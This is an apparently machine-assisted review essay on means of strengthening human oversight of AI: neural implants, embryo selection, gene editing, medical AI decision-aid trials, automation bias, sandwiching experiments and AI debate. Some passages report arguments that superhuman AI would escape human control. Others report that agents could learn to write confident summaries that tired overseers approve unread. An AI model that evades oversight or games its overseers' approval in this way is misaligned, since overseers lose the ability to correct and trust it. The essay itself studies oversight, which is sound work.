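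Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* disputes this. It estimates that movement alone conveys about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, sampled 10 times a second. The company sells high-bandwidth implants, so it has an interest in the answer, but it may well be right about its patients, since someone who wants to swing a golf club again won't be satisfied with telling a robot to do it. The calculation doesn't help the case for better overseers, though, because it treats every joint position as a separate free choice, and a reviewer's verdict on a piece of code doesn't depend on joint positions. The company also advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second for its device, but this measures the hardware's capacity rather than what a person has expressed through it.

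A better objection is that all these estimates come from behaviour. Even the cube solver has to show afterwards what they learned, so the data would miss any faster inner stream that never reached behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the size of any such stream is still an open empirical question, but gives reasons to expect that it isn't large. The brain evolved to run a body at the body's pace. Much of what an implant could read is also unfinished, such as words a person considered and rejected, or movements they planned and then cancelled. The person would have to select and confirm any of this before it could count as something they said, which also takes time.

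Implants could also feed text from a computer into the brain, but nobody knows how much this would speed up reading. People already recognise words quickly, and a reviewer who rereads a difficult function three times is presumably trying to understand it. Jiang doubts that implants could transfer skills, at least physical ones. A pianist's pattern of brain activity fits that pianist's hands, and copying it into another person's brain would not supply the years of correcting mistakes.

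### Whose verdict comes out

Taking verdicts through an implant can also distort them. Modern decoders use a language model to turn noisy signals into sentences, and the model favours whatever a person is likely to say. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, warns that this can make the output more fluent while it drifts away from what the user meant. That is mostly a nuisance in conversation, but an overseer is most useful when saying something unexpected, such as reporting a problem in an output that looks fine. After decoding a thousand approvals in a row, the system may decode a faint "not safe" as "safe". Nagarajan proposes that the system ask for confirmation when the signal is unclear or the stakes are high, which seems right but takes up some of the time the implant saved.

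Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, makes a more general version of the point with a simple model. It assumes that any processing which makes a decision truly the user's own has to happen in the user's brain. The brain can't exchange information with a machine faster than the brain itself can process it. The user's own part of the work therefore has a ceiling, however powerful the machine becomes, and a steadily improving AI will eventually pass it. The conclusion is nearly contained in the assumption, so the model isn't evidence about real implants, but it does describe the dilemma. The speed limit remains if the person does the extra thinking, while having the machine do it amounts to AI assistance that requires surgery, and the person may pass on the machine's mistakes.

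To avoid this limit, Kitamura proposes attaching extra brain tissue grown from stem cells, which is not subject to it in the model. However, a large enough addition might change who the user is.

### More connections within the brain

In *Prosthetic connectivity*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about ways to raise human intelligence, proposes using electrodes to connect parts of the brain to each other rather than to a computer. One set of electrodes would detect when neurons fire in one region, and a second set would stimulate neurons elsewhere in the brain. This would give the brain new long-distance connections, which it might learn to use.

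Implanted wires between brain regions might help because they can carry signals in less space than nerve fibres. More than half of the human cerebrum is white matter, the fibres that connect its regions. Fast fibres are thick, so the skull has room for only so many, and Benson-Tilsen infers that a shortage of connections limited how intelligent humans could evolve to be. Unlike a faster output channel, the wires would add capacity in the part of the brain that does the thinking, which is the slow step.

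The main bridge between the two halves of the brain has over 200 million fibres, so a noticeable increase in connectivity might take millions of new connections. The man in Card and colleagues' trial has 256 electrodes, all for recording, and a million would be about 4,000 times as many. Each electrode may damage a few neurons when it is inserted, which is tolerable for hundreds of electrodes but possibly not for millions. Ordinary electrodes also send only an on-or-off signal, whereas natural connections can inhibit a neuron as well as excite it, and they change with use. Benson-Tilsen suggests that tens of thousands of links might be enough if they joined regions that currently have almost no contact, for example by sending signals from the areas for abstract thought to the visual cortex, so that a person could in some sense see patterns in their own thinking.

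The premise may be wrong, because the brain may already have the connections it knows how to use, or its neurons may be close to the limit of what they can compute. Benson-Tilsen calls the idea speculation, advises against trying it without many animal experiments first, and would switch on new connections a few at a time so that any harm showed up early.

The same hardware could connect two people. In 2013, researchers at the University of Washington sent a simple signal from one person's brain to another's without surgery, but nobody has shown that two linked people reason better than two people talking. A second reviewer is useful for oversight because they make different mistakes from the first, but two people whose brains share half-formed thoughts would probably make more of the same mistakes.

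### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection requires no new hardware. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and let the embryos grow for a few days. A laboratory can take some cells from each embryo, read the DNA, and add up the small effects of many genetic variants into one predicted score. The parents then start the pregnancy with the highest-scoring embryo. The expected gain in IQ is

gain = i × r × s.

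The expected IQ gain from selecting the best of n embryos is i × r × s. Here i is how many standard deviations the best embryo lies above the average of the n, about 1.54 for ten embryos. The predictor's correlation with IQ within families is r, and the standard deviation of IQ among siblings is s. Because siblings resemble each other, s is about 11 points, compared with 15 in the general population. With ten embryos and an r of 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 11, or about 5 points.

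The correlation has to be measured within families because genetic scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Children of well-educated parents inherit certain variants and also grow up with more books, and the correlation among strangers reflects both. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so only the genetic part of the correlation is useful for choosing between them.

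The best current estimate of r, roughly 0.4, comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. In 2025 it compared siblings and corrected for the unreliability of the tests they had taken. Herasight profits from a high estimate, which is a reason for some caution, but comparing siblings is the right test. At 0.4, selecting the best of ten embryos gains 6.8 points. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the weaker predictors of the time.

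| Embryos | i | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.0 |

Many couples will have only as many embryos as the top row assumes, or fewer. Ten healthy embryos is a good result from IVF, particularly for women in their late thirties, and the highest-scoring embryo may fail to implant. The scores also predict less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the underlying data comes from Europeans. The gain is an average, and with r at 0.4, a selected child would score higher than a randomly chosen sibling only about two times in three.

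Still, a gain of 6.8 IQ points is 0.45 standard deviations, about twice the pooled effect of methylphenidate, and it lasts for life. On the earlier assumption that raters differ by 8 percentage points, it would add up to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. But employers can gain more by selecting among adults, who can start work next month. If a company gives ten applicants a test that correlates 0.8 with the ability it wants, and the applicants vary as much as the public does, the best scorer will be about 18 IQ points above their average. If applicants for such jobs vary only two-thirds as much, the gain is still 12 points.

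Embryo selection, unlike hiring, can increase the number of exceptional people. If every child came from the highest-scoring of ten embryos, ranked by a predictor that correlates with IQ at r = 0.4, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 230. That would matter for jobs that only a handful of people can do, but it would require nearly every family to use IVF. If only one birth in a hundred involved selection, the effect on the total would be tiny.

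Embryo selection would also take decades to help with oversight, because the children have to grow up first. Parents who choose an embryo today will have a baby in 2027. The child would be 18 in 2045 and might finish a doctorate in the early 2050s, though a prodigy could finish a few years sooner. A better genetic predictor would not shorten this wait.

Much bigger genetic gains would need many rounds of selection. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) considers making eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combining them into new embryos, and selecting again, all in the laboratory. It estimates that five such rounds could raise IQ by up to 65 points. Scientists have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but the human version is still at the research stage. The estimate is also shaky because it assumes that effects measured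 among ordinary people keep adding up far outside the measured range.

### Editing adult genes

Changing the genes of living adults would avoid the twenty-year wait. Doctors already use gene editing to treat patients. In 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved a treatment for sickle cell disease in which doctors remove blood-forming cells, edit them and put them back. In 2025, a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease, using a gene editor they had designed for his mutation and delivered to his liver.

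Those treatments change one gene, or one site in it, in cells that are fairly easy to reach. Intelligence involves thousands of variants, and a typical one shifts IQ by a fraction of a point. A ten-point gain would therefore take at least dozens of edits, and probably hundreds, in a large share of the brain's billions of neurons. Blood readily carries particles to the liver, but a barrier keeps most of them out of the brain. Each extra edit also adds a risk of cutting or changing DNA in the wrong place, and surgeons can't take neurons out to check them.

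Even perfect gene edits might not raise an adult's intelligence, because many of the variants probably act while the brain is forming, and editing them in a forty-year-old won't rebuild the brain. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), by GeneSmith and kman, sets out a plan for adult editing and treats this as one of the main uncertainties. Animal experiments could partly resolve it. No trial has edited genes in an adult's brain to raise intelligence.

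### Halting AI first

Some people who know all this still think augmentation is the most important thing to work on, provided that AI development stops first. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would escape human control and kill everyone, and they call for an international ban on building one. They think the most hopeful way forward after a ban is to make humans smarter.

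The argument is roughly that researchers have to make a superhuman AI safe on the first serious attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to try again, and that people are bad at such problems. They convince themselves that a plan will work and discover the flaw when it fails. More researchers of the present kind would not fix this, but much more able ones might see the flaw beforehand. They would also start out with human motives, which is a large advantage over asking an AI to solve the problem, since nobody can yet check an AI's goals. Benson-Tilsen holds a similar view and works mainly on the genetic route.

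A halt in AI progress would make every method in this section more useful. While AI keeps improving, a genetically selected child who will be ready to work as an overseer in 2050 comes too late to help with the systems of 2027. If AI stops improving, the capability gap stops growing, and even slow gains in human ability eventually close some of it.

One objection is that the halt would provide nearly all of the safety. Governments would have to maintain it for two or three decades, through elections and wars, while cheaper chips and better algorithms made it easier to break. If they could manage that, the world would be fairly safe whether or not anyone had been augmented. Supporters can reply that a halt is only a delay, and that a delay with no plan for ending it will end badly. This seems right, but the halt would still have to come first, and it would be much harder to achieve than augmentation.

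A gain of 6.8 IQ points is too small for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, which requires people who are far better than today's best researchers at noticing their own errors. The plan depends on repeated selection, heavy editing or new brain connections, none of which works in humans yet. It's also unclear whether IQ is what researchers lack. Brilliant people often talk themselves into bad plans, and higher intelligence may just give them better arguments for doing so.

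Augmented people might also choose to build more powerful AI instead of working on safety. A higher IQ doesn't make someone prefer safety research, and building more powerful AI pays better. Many of the cleverest people in the field already do it. A firm ban would reduce the damage augmented people could do, but they would also be the people best able to get round it.

Finally, unaugmented researchers could also use the twenty-five years to learn how neural networks work inside, or to build AI that is easier to check. Augmentation would have to add a good deal to what they would achieve anyway. Whether it would depends on whether unaugmented people could solve the problem given enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares think they probably couldn't. Researchers who think they could have reason to support a halt, but little reason to wait for children selected for higher intelligence.

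## Decision aids in medicine and in laboratory experiments

Some hospitals already use decision aids, which require neither surgery nor a twenty-year wait. Medicine also has independent answers to check decisions against, which AI oversight usually lacks. If a radiologist and a computer both call a mammogram clear when the woman has a tumour, a later diagnosis can reveal the mistake. Medical trials can therefore measure whether experts do better with machine advice, and sometimes whether they notice when the advice is bad.

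### Breast cancer screening

The largest trial is MASAI, which ran in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to look at.

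Sánchez (2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Among the first 80,033 women, 1.5% had a false alarm in both the group screened with AI and the group screened without it. The number of readings was 44% lower with AI.

The final results cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but the difference could easily be chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8%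 without. Specificity, the share of healthy women who got the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up in the next two years. Chance aside, the other 1.2 would presumably have surfaced after those two years or never. Finding a slow cancer early might save a woman's life or lead to treatment she didn't need, but MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

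MASAI also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that also tested AI alone. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore increased the number of cancers found by about 6%, although the margins of error overlap.

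### Doctors with a language model

A radiologist can quickly check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot again, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped less with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the explanation.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the suggested diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone, with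 a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%, so doctors would have scored much higher by copying its answers than they did by using it as an adviser.

Two later trials presented the advice in a more structured way and found gains. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the doctor's and commented on where the two disagreed. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors and showed GPT-5's suggestions to about half of them.

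| Trial | Measure | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Reasoning score | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis among top three | 37% | 58% | 77% |

Everett and colleagues report two scores for the AI alone, and neither differs significantly from the scores of the doctors who used it. The paper's 75% figure comes from the first answers doctors gave before seeing the AI's answers, not from a separate group.

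People who know less can gain even more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with a language model picked the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for students without one. In one case, 85% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. Students could hardly have checked the model's answer to a case that none of their classmates solved without it, so most of them probably accepted the answer on trust.

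### When teams beat their stronger member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), the pooled analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, compared human-AI teams with their stronger member. The average effect was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores have the 8-point spread assumed earlier, teams are on average nearly two points less accurate than their stronger member.

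According to the summary of the results in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), teams lost performance on average when the task was to make a decision and gained when it was to create something, such as a text. One likely reason is that a writer can keep the good parts of a draft and replace the rest, but someone judging safety must choose "safe" or "unsafe". Most oversight involves decisions like this.

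Teams also gained when the human was better than the AI, and lost when the AI was better. Some arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose two parties answer 100 yes-or-no questions, one with 90% accuracy and the other with 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions, and the stronger party is right on 27 of those. The oracle described earlier would gain 7 points over the stronger party, whether that was the human or the AI.

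But the human usually makes the final decision, and people tend to stick with their own answers. Sticking is right 27 times out of 34 if the human is the stronger party, and accepting good advice improves on that. If the AI is stronger, sticking is wrong 27 times out of 34, so the human would do better to accept the AI's answer every time, unless they could pick out most of the 7 exceptions.

Recchia and colleagues note that Vaccaro's team found no overall gain or loss when it looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer medical trials are more encouraging when doctors with AI are compared with doctors working alone, and they suggest that Goh and colleagues' result depended largely on how doctors used the chatbot. But doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of the three trials. As models improve, they outperform humans at more tasks, and on such tasks human-AI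 teams have tended to do worse than the AI alone.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. It is one cause of over-reliance, and another is not knowing enough to tell that the answer is wrong.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced gave the right rating 82% and 46% of the time, respectively. The experiment compared good advice with bad, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice.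 Real screening software also makes far fewer errors.

A smaller study in the same review did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts, while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. This is the most direct medical evidence on whether people catch an AI's errors while using it. The AI had only failed to mark these cancers, and the readers seem to have taken the missing marks to mean that no cancer was present.

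This is compatible with the good results from MASAI. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10. Readers would find about 7 of those 10 without the AI and about 4 with it. If the AI's marks help them find 4 more of the other 90, they find about one more cancer overall, even though they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

People also follow bad advice from each other. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, it reduced their accuracy by similar amounts whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Adding a second human reviewer may therefore do the same kind of harm as adding an AI assistant if that reviewer gives an opinion first.

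### Deciding before seeing the advice

The doctors in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial had to answer before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, which is the remedy for over-reliance mentioned earlier. Bad advice seems to have done them little harm. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But GPT-5 was probably also right in many of those 69 cases, so wrong advice may have misled doctors more often than one time in 69.

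The doctors ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor accepted the correction in only 85. Taking GPT-5's advice would have fixed the other 93 errors. The doctors gave up a right answer in one case.

People may also put less effort into their first answers when they expect advice. Doctors who knew that advice was coming got 25% right before they saw it, while the group that never got advice scored 37%. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since the two groups contained different people. But if people do hold back at first, their first answers are a weaker check on the AI, and comparing each doctor before and after the advice would exaggerate the AI's contribution. That comparison gives a gain of 32 points, while comparing the two groups gives 20.

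Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Overall scores were similar, at 85% for doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and 82% for those who gave their own first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about 9% higher. The AI was better than the doctors, though, so anything that drew them towards its answers would tend to raise their average score, even if it made them worse at spotting its mistakes.

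The transcripts also showed that when doctors went first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently, but its analysis seemed to drift towards their answers. An overseer who wants an independent second opinion should probably leave their own out of the prompt.

Other remedies have weaker support. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared several formats for advice in radiology. A standard answer from the model improved doctors' accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses improved it by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. According to Sánchez, explanations of how an AI reached its answer can make people trust it more without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training does not fully protect doctors from bad advice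 either. In another trial, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, but those who received deliberately flawed advice still reasoned less accurately than those who received normal advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

Using AI may also leave people worse at the job when it is switched off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI that marks possible growths on the screen generally raises this rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7%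 without, although a trial at Zhou's own hospital found no benefit.

Four Polish clinics introduced this kind of AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

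Budzyń and colleagues found that the same 19 doctors detected adenomas less often without AI once they had started using it on other days. The study had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI over the same months, so it can't show that AI caused the decline. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

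The doctors were also busier. Venet Osmani, an expert in medical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Doctors in a hurry may miss more. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to test this explanation.

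Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had nearly 28 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have grown used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when it was off. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. The number of advanced adenomas they found, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

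A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting harm. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, there was no clear change between the first and last phases.

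The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial would also have missed a decline that affected only the smallest growths. Its results for experienced doctors are uncertain enough to allow for a modest decline, though probably not one as large as the Polish estimate.

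### Do agents wear down their overseers?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, actions and results faster than a person can follow, and keeps asking for permission to continue. The overseer gets tired of approving and stops reading closely. Because the agent does the work, the overseer also gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, and so is least prepared when something goes wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

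Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired overseers approve whatever is short and confident, the agent learns to write short, confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Researchers have not tested this effect in medicine.

The medical evidence supports part of this argument. Readers using AI seem to become less alert to what it misses, as the eye-tracking study found. But this happens while the AI is on and needn't involve any lasting loss of ability. Evidence for lasting loss is much weaker. One study may point to it, and another found none. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but this does not show that those people had become worse at writing or checking essays.

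Agents could still erode their users' skills more than medical AI does. An endoscopist who uses AI still steers the camera, watches the screen and removes growths, and so keeps practising, but a programmer who only approves an agent's code may stop writing code altogether. The colonoscopy studies would then understate the danger for programmers, though nobody has yet followed programmers as Pedersen and colleagues followed doctors.

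One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. The Norwegian results give the objection some support, since the doctors did about as well after using AI as before. But these doctors used one system for one job, which is much easier to get used to than a new agent every few months.

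The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose include answering before seeing the agent's recommendation, rotating staff and regularly doing the work without AI. They don't estimate how well these work. The Polish doctors already did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and the detection rate fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, regular practice without AI was not enough to prevent it.

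### Reading more and catching more

Medicine gives good evidence that AI can increase throughput. With 44% fewer readings of mammograms, the same radiologists could screen about 1.8 times as many women without reading any faster. If each reading counts equally, nearly nine in ten mammograms must have gone to one radiologist instead of two. There was no clear saving of time where doctors consulted a language model case by case. Doctors in Goh and colleagues' study took about nine minutes per case with or without GPT-4, and completion times did not differ significantly in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial either.

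There is much less evidence that AI helps people catch its errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats detecting errors as a separate goal from complementarity. Average accuracy can also rise without achieving either goal, as it did for the kidney doctors, who improved by 20 points but remained well behind the AI. None of these medical trials found that an aid made doctors better at noticing its errors. The most hopeful result is that doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer rarely gave up a right answer, but this means they kept the judgement they already had, not that they got better at catching errors.

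MASAI reduced the reading workload by having one person instead of two read most of the mammograms that the AI rated low risk. That was reasonable because the researchers could count the cancers that appeared later and so find out what the single readers had missed. A company that sent most of an agent's output to one reviewer instead of two would need a similar check. It could plant known errors in the output, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, or have a second person review a random sample of the items that the AI had marked safe.

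## Novices who question a stronger model or judge a debate

Planting known errors, or having a second person check a sample, only works if somebody can tell which answers are right. When an AI system knows more than every available expert, nobody can, so it is hard to find out whether a method of supervision works. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called sandwiching, which tests the method on questions too hard for the overseer but not for experts.

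### Sandwiching

A sandwiching experiment needs a task on which a model does better than ordinary people and experts do better than the model. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written, and the experts then score the result. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get a chatbot to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. They would be in much the same position as the overseers of a superhuman system, except that experts could identify their mistakes.

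Samuel Bowman's team at Anthropic, which is not the team behind the knapsack trial, ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). They simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by replacing live experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. The questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. The model was a chat assistant that is very weak by today's standards.

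| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both tasks, so they achieved complementarity just by chatting. They worked out their own ways of testing the model. Some reset the conversation to see whether the model gave the same answer twice, or asked about each option separately. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then checked whether it appeared in the text.

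The result encouraged researchers because novices had gotten this much out of an unreliable model with no special technique. A technique designed for supervision, such as debate, might do even better. The result also showed that people could study how to supervise superhuman systems before any existed.

Bowman and colleagues' results call for caution. The study left out the best unaided performer on each task because those two people beat the model by themselves, leaving only four participants per task. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. They were sometimes very confident in false claims the model had made.

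### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who reset the conversation, supposedly a good way to catch the model's mistakes, were also right less often. The story questions showed no such pattern.

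This fits a simpler explanation of the gain, that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. It doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm, since people presumably talk for longer about harder questions.

Some rough arithmetic shows how well that rule can do. With four options, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, like the unaided participants. Suppose they copy the model instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, as it was overall when asked plainly. They then score

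0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.755,

almost exactly what people with the model achieved. The match is partly luck. The model probably does worse on questions that people find hard, and people don't always know what they know. On the story questions the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the real score. There, participants could check the model's quotations against the text, which may account for the difference.

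The rule works even if nobody notices a mistake, as long as the person knows some things the model doesn't. As the model improves, there are fewer of these things, and the gain falls to zero once the model knows everything the person knows.

### Questions that novices know nothing about

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that participants knew little about, namely law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, an OpenAI system from 2023, got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and were advised to use the questioning techniques from the earlier study. Half also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it.

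Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% afterwards and the others 69%, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong. They answered 72 of these questions correctly, or 38%, but that overstates how many errors they caught. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant pressed the wrong button, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, the participant noticed contradictions in the model's answers or pieced the correct answer together from them. Questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the model's errors, and would probably expose fewer if the model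 contradicted itself less often.

People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. This is the most hopeful result for oversight, although the researchers had not planned the comparison. These participants also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so the arguments may simply have made them warier. Being warier did not lower their overall score when the model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, but it easily could if the model were wrong on only one in a hundred.

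The second experiment gave people much more time. 
In it, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw GPT-4's answer first, which was again right 75% of the time, and half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to check. The list did not help, as people with it scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, both groups did about as well as they would have by copying GPT-4's answers.

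The research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer when that answer was wrong. This happened even in the second batch of participants, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. A wrong answer to a legal question can contain many true statements, and each one that a participant verified may have made the conclusion look sounder.

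Ten more people did the research without seeing the AI's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are far too few to rely on, but if the average holds up, people who research a question before seeing the AI's answer do about as well as people who see it first, and their mistakes are probably less like the AI's.

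In the version that appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results cover only these simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight as a whole. Researchers have tested debate, a more elaborate method, on people several times.

### Debate over a hidden text

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. In the first tests with people, in 2022, short debates did not help participants answer reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset.

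Results were better when researchers hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, the debaters, most of them human, could read and quote the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and quotations. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it.

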